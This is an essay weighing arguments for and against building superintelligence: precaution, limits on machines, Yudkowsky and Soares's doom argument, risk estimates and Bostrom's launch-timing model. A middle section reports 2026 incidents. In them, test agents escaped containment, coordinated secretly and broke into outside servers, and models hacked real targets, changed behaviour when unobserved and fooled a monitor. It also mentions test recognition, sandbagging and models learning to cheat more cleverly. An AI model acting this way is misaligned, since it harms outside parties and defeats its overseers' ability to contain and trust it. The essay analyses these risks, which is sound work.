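The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote that scientific progress will bring great misery "unless it is accompanied by progress in ethics". As the essay in The New Atlantis points out, progress in ethics could mean inventing new ideals or living up to old ones. People have improved a good deal by the second standard. Slavery was legal in much of the world in 1800, and hardly any government would defend it today. So the serious version of the claim about wisdom is that it grows too slowly.

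One test is how long people take to deal with a danger after somebody points it out. Doctors and chemists warned about lead in gasoline in the 1920s, but Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, didn't stop until 2021. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer came faster, 13 years after two chemists first warned about the gases in spray cans. The length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, however, grew roughly 1,400-fold in a little over three years. Task length and political response time aren't directly comparable, but governments would still have to move much faster on AI than they did on the ozone layer.

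In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that older moral philosophy dealt mostly with neighbors and the near future because people's actions rarely reached any further. Modern technology can change the whole planet for centuries, he argued, but people's ability to predict such changes has not kept up. He concluded that people have a duty to look for possible harms and, when the stakes are that high and forecasts conflict, to give more weight to the bad one. In his view, no one has the right to gamble with humanity's existence, even though people may gamble with their own money.

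As an exception, Jonas allowed a leader to stake everything to escape a terrible future, but not to reach a wonderful one. On that view, the hope of curing cancer could not justify risking extinction, but protecting humanity from another threat to its survival perhaps could. A supporter of AI who accepts Jonas's rule therefore has to argue that the world is in grave danger without AI.

A common reply is that people have given similar warnings about everything. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates tells a story in which an Egyptian king complains that writing will make people forgetful. False alarms make the next warning less credible, but it is hard to say by how much, because people enjoy repeating silly warnings and forget sound ones, such as those about lead. The strength of the argument from false alarms also depends on how much harm comes from heeding a warning and how much from ignoring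 a true one. Even a poor record can justify caution when caution does little harm. Suppose 19 warnings out of 20 are false, heeding a warning does 1 unit of harm, and ignoring a true one does 100. Heeding all 20 then does 20 units of harm, and ignoring them all does 100. If heeding a warning does 10 units of harm, because it means giving up a valuable technology, the totals are 200 and 100, and ignoring the warnings is better.

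The more damaging objection is that Jonas's rule can forbid everything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005) to strong forms of the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting against serious dangers before there is proof. Suppose that building advanced AI brings a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, and that not building it leaves a 1 percent chance that everyone will die in a pandemic AI would have stopped. Both choices have the same worst outcome, so a rule based only on worst outcomes forbids both. Comparing the probabilities would decide between them, but it requires the kind of forecast Jonas distrusted.

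Governments have mostly adopted a milder version of the precautionary principle. They agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version avoids Sunstein's objection, but it also forbids very little.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried in 2006 to defend a stronger version by limiting when it applies. Borrowing from John Rawls, he proposed choosing the option with the best worst case only if people have no reliable probabilities, if some of the other outcomes are unacceptable, and if people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Superintelligence plausibly meets the first two conditions, but the third does not hold for everyone. A healthy forty-year-old may be content with the world as it is, but the cautious option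 guarantees nothing to someone dying of a disease that AI might cure, so that person cares very much about the gains.

Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was more specific than Jonas about what people should give up. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an article in *Wired* in April 2000, he singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy feared that these, unlike nuclear weapons, would need little more than knowledge, and that their products could copy themselves, so one accident or one malicious person could do unlimited damage. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that scientists would stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. They would be subject to inspections and take an oath like the one doctors take. He cited as a precedent the United States' decision to give up biological weapons.

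Twenty-six years later, nobody has built the self-copying nanomachines that worried him. Genetic engineering has produced vaccines and treatments for inherited diseases, and no engineered germ is known to have caused mass deaths. If biologists had taken his advice in full, people would have died without those treatments. But his guess that computers would be powerful enough to match human intelligence by about 2030 no longer seems as wild as it did to many readers at the time.

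John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who study how people use technology, replied that Joy had ignored the role of society. They argued that engineers predict what a technology can do but forget that customers, courts and protesters help determine whether it is adopted. Genetically modified food, for example, had looked unstoppable until the public turned against it. This is a good reply to Joy's pessimism, but it also supports his proposal, since it means people can refuse a technology.

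### Limits worth keeping

Someone could reject every argument so far, expect AI to be safe, controllable and fairly shared, and still think people should not hand some things over to it. Joseph Weizenbaum came to this view through ELIZA, a chatbot he wrote at MIT in the 1960s that imitated a therapist by reflecting people's statements back at them. According to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*, he was unsettled that people seemed to have meaningful conversations with a program he had never meant as therapy. His friend Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist, was much more hopeful about machines. Colby had worked at a state mental hospital where patients were lucky to see a therapist once a month.

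Weizenbaum set out his objections in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). However intelligent machines become, he wrote, "there are some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans" (quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine*, 2025). A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *What computers shouldn't do*, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among his examples. He objected in particular to replacing people in any role that calls for respect, understanding and love.

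In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) said that he saw no way to put an upper limit on a computer's intelligence. He argued that this intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns, because a computer learns about the world without growing up as a human being among other human beings. He was replying to a hostile review in which John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, made the common mistake of reading him as saying that computers would never be clever enough.

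McCarthy agreed that computers should not do what nobody should do, which is close to the minimal rule Weizenbaum gave computer scientists: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do" (Fuchs-Kittowski, 2023). But McCarthy saw nothing wrong with machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that what the treatment does to the patient also matters. He feared that patients who confided in a machine would come to see themselves as objects, just as some surgeons, after years of cutting and sewing, come to see everyone that way, including themselves.

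Researchers can test part of this. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth reported a trial in which 210 adults with mental health problems either used a therapy chatbot or went on a waiting list. Among the depressed patients who used the chatbot, symptoms of depression fell by about half on average. That supports Colby, although a waiting list is a weak comparison. Research mentioned in the Computer History Museum's introduction to McCorduck's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* also supports him. It found that people tell computers more about their health than they tell doctors because they don't feel judged. Neither result shows whether patients' view of themselves changed for the worse. Researchers could measure that too, but not whether a better mood is worth a poorer idea of what a person is.

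Weizenbaum also thought researchers should avoid projects with irreversible side effects that they could not fully foresee. His main example was speech recognition. According to another slide, the University of St Andrews' *And finally …*, he suspected that it would be too expensive even for a large hospital, that the Navy would use it to control ships, and that governments would use it to listen in on telephone calls. The example has not aged well, because phones now recognize speech for free and people who can't type depend on it. But the eavesdropping he predicted happened too. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed that the US National Security Agency had learned to turn recorded calls into searchable text.

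Wiener was uneasy about removing the greatest human limit, death. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he describes a dinner at which a group of doctors, one of them a Nobel laureate, talked freely about curing old age. He found the idea terrifying, mostly for the doctors' sake. He thought humanity could not survive if nobody died, so doctors would have to decide whose lives to stop prolonging, and every patient would see their doctor as a possible executioner. He also thought people would owe so much to the past that they could not face new problems. The 150-year lifespans Amodei forecasts would bring a milder form of the same trouble.

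Wiener approved of using medicine to restore what someone has lost. He belonged to a group that worked on artificial hands, which pick up electrical signals from the muscles left in the forearm and use them to drive motors. He also described how pressure gauges in the fingers could give the wearer back a sense of touch. He wrote approvingly, too, of devices such as radar that give people abilities they never had.

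People in good health find it much easier to praise limits. Before insulin came into use in 1922, a child with type 1 diabetes usually died within a year or two, and nobody now argues that this taught families something valuable. In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to catch this kind of bias. Under the test, someone who thinks it would be bad for people to live to 150, and also bad for them to die at 50, should explain why the present lifespan happens to be about right. Wiener could do so, since he thought medicine and society depended on people dying at roughly the rate they do. But that is a practical problem, and new institutions might solve it.

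Religious critics can give a reason that does not depend on institutions. On May 15, 2026, Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on protecting the human person in the time of AI. The Pillar's *'Magnifica humanitas'* (2026) notes that he chose the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on labor in the industrial revolution.

Leo contrasts two biblical building projects, Babel and Jerusalem, where the prophet Nehemiah finds the walls in ruins and gathers a discouraged people to rebuild them. Since both involve building, the comparison fits his statement that the choice is not a yes or no to technology. According to the Vatican's summary, the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Magnifica Humanitas*, he values technical development as an expression of human creativity but objects when it becomes the standard for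 judging everything else. He and his predecessor Francis call this the "technocratic paradigm", the habit of treating nature and people as material to control and asking only whether the control is efficient. In a message about the encyclical, in the Order of the Holy Sepulchre's *Scegliamo la via di Neemia*, he tells readers not to fear AI.

Most of his warnings concern particular areas of life. People need an education that teaches them to tell truth from falsehood when anyone can fake anything. Work loses its human value when efficiency is all that matters. Dependence on digital services that collect huge amounts of data threatens freedom. In war, automation can take life-and-death decisions away from anyone who could feel responsible for them, which was also Wiener's complaint about the gadget worshiper.

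Someone of any faith or none could agree with all of that. But Leo's criticism of transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, relies on Christian beliefs. He holds that human beings are made in the image of God, that God became human, and that human greatness lies in freedom, love and grace, not in technical power. A Christian who believes this has a strong reason to doubt that a longer-lived or more intelligent species would be a greater one, but the argument gives anyone who doesn't believe it much less reason to reject a longer life.

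The encyclical also mixes a factual claim with a moral one. Leo says AI lacks experiences, values and feelings, and therefore cannot and should not take over responsibility from people. Scientists and philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could ever have experiences. A secular critic can leave that question open and still argue that a judge or general should answer personally for a decision, because other people can then question and punish whoever made it.

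No one can tell from the images of Babel and Jerusalem which of the two an AI project resembles. A company that hopes to cure disease will see itself as rebuilding Jerusalem, while its critics will look at the same data centers and see Babel. A detail in the Book of Nehemiah is more useful than the contrast. Many of the builders repaired the stretch of wall in front of their own houses, so they had to live behind the wall they repaired.

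## The argument that a failure could not be corrected

Steam boilers, like airliners, became safe only after they had killed people. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state adopted boiler rules two years later, American engineers published a national code in 1915, and explosions became much rarer. People can learn this way only if someone survives a failure to study it and build the next machine differently, and some critics think a failure involving superintelligence would leave no one able to do that.

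Suppose the first version of a machine has a 20 percent chance of a disastrous failure, and engineers halve that chance with each new version. The expected number of disasters over all versions is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + … = 0.4, which would be a good record for an aircraft maker. But if a single disaster would kill everyone, humanity would have only about a 65 percent chance of surviving (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × … ≈ 0.65).

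### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made this case at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In outline, it runs:

1. Developers train AI models instead of designing them piece by piece, so they don't know in detail how the models work.
2. Training a model to get good results does not fix what it will pursue in new situations.
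3. A superintelligence that pursued the wrong things could overpower humanity.
4. Nobody would be left to correct that mistake, so the first such system would have to be safe without a full test.

Therefore, nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods.

Few AI researchers dispute the empirical claim that developers train models they only partly understand. A large language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, which training adjusts little by little so that the model's answers score better. Engineers understand this procedure very well and can identify some of the patterns that form inside a model, but they can't read the numbers the way a programmer reads code and work out what the model will do next.

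Yudkowsky and Soares base their claim about what models pursue on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, and a taste for sugar helped because sugar provided calories. Once people understood chemistry, they invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a trained AI system to pursue whatever correlated with high scores in training, and they expect this to diverge from what its trainers wanted once the system has more options.

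Training can go wrong like this, as it did with OpenAI's boat-racing agent. How often this happens, and whether developers can correct it in time, are unsettled empirical questions. The analogy with evolution is also imperfect, because evolution could not inspect early humans, notice the problem and retrain them.

The claim that a superintelligence could overpower humanity is a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares think a system with the wrong goals would have reason to push people aside, as in Bostrom's example of the solar system turned into computing hardware. Their book includes a story of how a takeover might happen, which, as Scott Alexander's *Book Review* notes, they present only as an example. Experiments can test parts of the forecast, such as whether AI systems can break into computers or persuade people, but nobody could safely test all of it.

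The step about the missing second test is close to pure logic if the forecast is right. Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that science usually gets unlimited retries, while this problem has a "first critical try". He did not say that alignment is impossible, only that people were not on course to solve it in time. (Norbert Wiener had worried in 1960 about machines too fast to stop, but he did not assume that the first failure would be the last.)

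Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop work on superintelligence. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky responds to people who hope AI will find cures by arguing that a rushed superintelligence would kill the patients those cures are meant to save.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the computers meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a very hard test of hacking ability. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they set up a message board, shared stolen credentials and divided up the work. Most of them did not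 need to do this work because they already had the answers, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found them.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data, and the economic damage was small.

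OpenAI did correct the failure, but slowly. One of its teams had noticed in late May that an agent was using the message board and that agents were reaching the internet. The people who handled a related outage in July did not realize how much this mattered. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system by July 8, but the agents were back on the internet the same day. An alarm led OpenAI to the wider break-in only on July 19, eight days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face. OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", then locked the main model away, delayed training runs and tightened its monitoring.

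Anthropic also had incidents, though less severe ones. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error by its testing partner left them online. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. An internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real, but it usually continued when researchers reran the episode. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

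In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. After more analysis, it concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still went ahead and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. This is somewhat reassuring, because the worst scenarios involve an AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough to win. But Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. One of Anthropic's new monitors would also have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning convinced it that nothing real was at stake.

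Anthropic's tests before release had not shown misalignment this severe. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took seriously harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic says it can't be sure that this improvement carries over outside the simulation.

For now, the main protection may be that the models are not capable enough to do catastrophic damage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that in August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at the testing group METR, reviewed that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that it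 was right, but mainly because of the limits on what the models could do. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

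This part of the evidence best fits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. A system that is safe only because it is weak stops being safe when it becomes strong, and developers are trying to make their systems stronger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and behavior might change suddenly as models grow. Tests may also become less informative. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic found models sometimes recognized a test and changed their behavior, and that it warned a model could deliberately do badly to hide its capabilities.

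How soon this matters depends on how fast capabilities grow. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. But Anthropic withheld the most important data behind METR's estimate that the company's pace had roughly doubled, and OpenAI found only a small speedup on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Two companies with comparable models have therefore given outsiders quite different indications of how much time is left.

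### Can people learn from the smaller failures?

Dario Amodei takes the danger seriously but rejects the claim that disaster is nearly certain. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that the pessimists mistake a loose argument about incentives for a proof. He thinks people who don't build AI systems greatly underestimate how often neat theories about those systems turn out to be wrong. He says models pick up many humanlike motives from human writing and do not simply pursue one goal at any cost.

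In one of his examples, Anthropic told a model not to cheat but trained it on tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated and then began to misbehave in unrelated ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad character. Telling the model that cheating was acceptable in training largely stopped the other misbehavior. It is hard to imagine anyone working that out from theory. The example counts against confident predictions of doom and shows that researchers can find and fix a problem. But Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a developer who keeps being surprised should not be confident about a much stronger system.

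By September 2026, Amodei himself was warning that within 6 to 12 months, agents as misaligned as the ones in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He still thinks trial and error can work if developers slow down. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because studying that year's models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and break into computers, so researchers can learn much more from them.

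Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to have far more time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and institutions to change how they work. The later stages are usually slow. At first, factory owners who adopted electricity replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they rearranged their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, and especially slowly where mistakes can kill, because companies and regulators demand evidence that a system works.

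Critics of this argument say that an AI system that badly misunderstands its instructions will probably do so in some minor job long before anyone puts it in charge of a power grid, which would leave time to catch the error. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a very capable system has little power if it can't move money or run machinery, and that people decide how much access to give it.

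The Hugging Face incident is a problem for this view. The main model was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the slow spread of products through the economy did not restrain it. The agents also gained internet access that OpenAI had not given them. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that the harm was small, that better isolation would have prevented it, and that companies are now improving their isolation. Their theory is much stronger for hospitals and banks than for AI companies' own computers, where a loss of control would probably begin.

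Other skeptics go further and treat the incidents as good news. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* compares them to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype to its limits to find out where it breaks. All of the high-profile incidents occurred in training or testing, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. The comparison is weaker because these tests damaged companies that had not agreed to take part.

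In a related objection, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares dwell on accidents in spacecraft and nuclear reactors but leave out all the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where every rung brings a reward until one explodes and kills everyone. Barak thinks experience with AI so far does not suggest that such a rung exists.

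In the discussion under Barak's essay, Yudkowsky replied that gradual progress does not remove the problem. At some point people pass from failures they can observe to a failure that "kills the observer", and what they learned before that point has to work after it. He is right that taking many small steps does not make the last one testable. But the size of the steps matters. If engineers have tested a bridge with 99 tons, they can be fairly confident that it will hold 100, but much less confident if they have tested it with only 10.

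The disagreement is mostly about how similar the last safe system and the first dangerous one would be. Unlike a bridge, an AI system might behave differently during an inspection. If it recognized tests and had something to gain by passing them, good results would be weak evidence of how it would behave once it could overpower human control. In the incidents of 2026, models misbehaved in plain view, which suggests that developers can still learn a lot from watching them.

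Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same events. Paul Christiano helped invent the main method for training chatbots on human ratings and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He thinks the Hugging Face agents followed almost the same course that an attempted takeover would. They did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over, but he thinks conflicts between people and AI systems could escalate that far. He also warns that when developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A correction can then hide the problem without fixing it.

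Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, deny in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the theory of doom is scientific. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book should contain far more evidence, given its confident title. They have a point about the book's central forecast. If AI systems misbehave, that supports the forecast, and if they behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares can say that the real test has not come yet.

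Parts of the theory can be tested, though. If developers could reliably predict how a new model would act in unfamiliar situations, the claim that training does not determine what models pursue would be much weaker. Anthropic's failure to foresee the break-ins suggests that developers can't do this yet. That is evidence for caution, but it falls well short of showing that everyone would die.

### Estimates of the chance of catastrophe

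People in AI often ask one another for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Christiano says that no quantitative model can supply this number and that there are no similar past events to compare with. Any figure is therefore someone's judgment.

Two large studies have collected such judgments. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 that included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars.

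| Who | When | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | Near certain |
| Paul Christiano | Late 2026 | AI takeover, if developers build as fast and as easily as they can | About 50 percent |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25 percent |
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | Human extinction within 30 years | 10 to 20 percent |
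| AI researchers in Grace's survey | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power | 5 percent (median) |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3 percent (median) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38 percent (median) |
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist | By 2024 | Human extinction from AI | Less than from an asteroid |

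These estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes. Christiano's includes takeovers that leave most people alive, while Hinton's does not. Christiano's estimate of even odds also assumes that nobody slows down. He thinks the risk is lower with realistic policies, though still "exceptionally high". In April 2023 he had put the overall chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent.

Small changes in a question's wording can change researchers' estimates of the risk. Grace's team asked some researchers how likely it was that any advance in AI would cause human extinction or a similar loss of human power, and their median answer was 5 percent. It asked others about the same outcome caused specifically by humans losing control of AI. Their median answer was 10 percent, although the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one.

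The results also depend on who answers. Only about 15 percent of the researchers Grace's team contacted took part. People who think AI could be catastrophic are more likely to study the danger for a living, so experts on AI risk are not a neutral sample. Superforecasters have better records, but they earned them on questions that resolve within a few years and mostly concern familiar kinds of events.

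Much of the remaining gap comes from multiplying uncertain steps. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps. He gave them probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, each assuming the earlier steps had happened, and the product is about 5 percent. Soares reviewed the report and put the total above 77 percent. Raising each of six steps from 61 to 96 percent raises the product from about 5 to about 78 percent.

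Yudkowsky objects that this method tends to produce estimates that are too low, because people forget how much more likely a later step becomes once the earlier ones have happened, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. But telling a single vivid story can make an estimate too high, because people forget how many things have to go wrong in it.

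Debate has done little to bring the sides together. In a follow-up study in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics spend weeks going through the arguments. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the skeptics' was about 0.1 percent. Over the next thousand years, however, the worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at roughly 40 percent, and the skeptics put it at roughly 30 percent. They disagreed far more about how soon AI might become that dangerous than about whether it ever would.

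Mother Jones quoted Christiano in November 2026 as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or AI would overthrow a government. Most people who worry about such risks expect them to take a few years. Six months without such an event would do little to show who is right. If one person gives it a 10 percent chance and another gives it 0.1 percent, they expect a quiet period with 90 and 99.9 percent probability. A disaster would be much stronger evidence, because the first person thought it a hundred times more likely, but by then it might be too late to use the information.

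## The human cost of delay

While the world waits for better evidence about AI, about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year, most of them from age-related diseases. If superintelligence could cure those diseases and slow aging, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths.

Nick Bostrom, better known for warning about superintelligence, has worked this argument out in more detail than anyone else. In 2003 he argued that safety matters far more than speed if future people count. But in 2026 he argued that people alive today, if they consider only themselves, should often accept a large risk of extinction to get superintelligence within a few years.

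### The dragon-tyrant

Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2002; republished in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2005) describes a world where a dragon demands 10,000 people every evening, and eventually 100,000. The dragon stands for aging, so its victims are always old. Weapons and poison don't harm it, and over the centuries people adapt. They have children early, and learned men say that being eaten is part of being human. The king builds a railway to deliver the victims on time, and managing the dragon takes up a seventh of the economy.

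Then engineers find a material that can pierce the dragon's scales. At a public hearing, the king's adviser on morality objects that getting rid of the dragon would undermine human dignity. A small boy says he wants his granny back, and the crowd takes his side. The engineers take twelve years to build a missile that kills the dragon, and the king regrets that they started so late.

The story is a good answer to people who praise a limit mainly because nobody has been able to remove it. It is a weaker guide to AI, because the missile can't wipe out the kingdom. Yet the king still turns down a chance to launch a week early and save 700,000 people, because he wants the engineers to check everything again. A miss would set the project back about four years, which means about 146 million more deaths at 100,000 a day. The extra week is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a miss by more than about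 half a percentage point (0.7 ÷ 146 ≈ 0.5 percent).

### Why safety comes first if future people count

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like an overwhelming case for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10 trillion stars. If an advanced civilization could support 10 billion people around each star, 10²³ people could be alive at once. If each person lived about a century, every second of delay in settling those stars would mean that more than 10 trillion fewer people ever live.

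Delay would prevent some future lives, but extinction would prevent all of them. Suppose the stars stay usable for a billion years. A delay of 10 million years would then waste 1 percent of the future, and an extra percentage point of extinction risk would waste the same amount on average. Stars and galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Nobody is proposing to delay AI for anywhere near that long. Someone who gives future people equal weight should therefore choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed.

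The conclusion depends on discounting the future very little. At a constant discount rate of 1 percent a year, a one-year delay loses 1 percent of the future's value, so reducing extinction risk by one percentage point justifies only about one year of delay. Bostrom thinks his conclusion could hold with some discounting, but a rate of 1 percent a year would greatly weaken it.

He also considered people who take a person-affecting view. For them, extinction would have taken about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a disaster he put in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. But if some of those people could live long enough to enjoy very advanced technology, they had a reason to want it soon. They would have to balance their risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone, a tradeoff he quantified 23 years later.

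### The surgery analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient faces a small risk of death each day, and those risks add up. The operation carries one large risk but could give the patient many healthy years, so a dying patient may have good reason to accept it, while a healthy person has no reason to play Russian roulette.

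His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. World life expectancy is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. If building it succeeds, he assumes medicine will keep everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year. At a constant death rate, the average remaining lifetime is 1 divided by that rate, or about 1,400 years.

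Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Building it then gives the average person (1 − x) × 1400 more years, and never building it gives 40. The two are equal when

(1 − x) × 1400 = 40, so x = 1 − 40/1400 ≈ 0.97.

Building superintelligence raises average life expectancy if the risk is below 97 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the assumption that success would give people 1,400 more years. If success would give them only 60 more, the threshold falls to 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. The 150-year lifespans that Amodei forecasts would leave the average person about 117 more years, which puts the threshold at about 66 percent. Bostrom also allows for life after success being better. If each year were twice as good, the threshold would rise to about 99 percent for 1,400 years and about 67 percent for 60 years.

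An average can hide the most likely outcome. At a risk just under 97 percent, people would almost certainly die at once, and only the very long lives in the remaining cases make up for it. A reader on the online forum LessWrong noticed that in a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lets x stand for the share of humanity that dies. Killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years would then score as well as the gamble.

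Bostrom answered that the model was meant only to show that life expectancy rises if the risk is below 97 percent, not that such a risk is acceptable, although his paper heads its table of thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk". He added that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes. These answers are fair, but they mean that average life expectancy can't settle whether to build superintelligence.

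Another reader asked why everyone should expect to get the treatments. Suppose one person in ten gets them and the others live for 40 more years as before. The average remaining lifespan after success is 0.1 × 1400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the threshold is still 77 percent, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no gain in lifespan.

### When to launch

People can also wait for a safer launch. Suppose safety research cuts the risk p at a steady rate k, so that after t years it has fallen from p₀ to p₀e^(−kt). Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. In Bostrom's model these are 1/40 and 1/1400. (He knows that there may be no single moment of launch, and assumes one to keep the model simple.)

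Consider waiting one more year. A share m₀ of people die during that year and lose their chance of a long life, which was worth (1 − p)/m₁ years to each of them. The others gain because the risk falls by about kp, which is worth kp/m₁ years, and they also live through the year itself. The best time to launch is when the loss equals the gain:

m₀(1 − p)/m₁ = kp/m₁ + 1

Multiplying by m₁ and solving for p gives

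p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

People should wait while the risk is above this level and launch once it gets there. Starting from p₀, the wait is

t = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Bostrom's appendix reaches the same formula with calculus, by finding the launch date that gives the highest expected number of remaining years. If the starting risk is 50 percent, it works out as follows:

| Rate at which the risk falls (k) | Launch once the risk is | Wait |
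|---|---|---|
| 0.02 a year | 54 percent or less | None |
| 0.03 a year | 44 percent | 4.1 years |
| 0.1 a year | 19 percent | 9.5 years |
| 0.5 a year | 4.6 percent | 4.8 years |
| 2 a year | 1.2 percent | 1.9 years |

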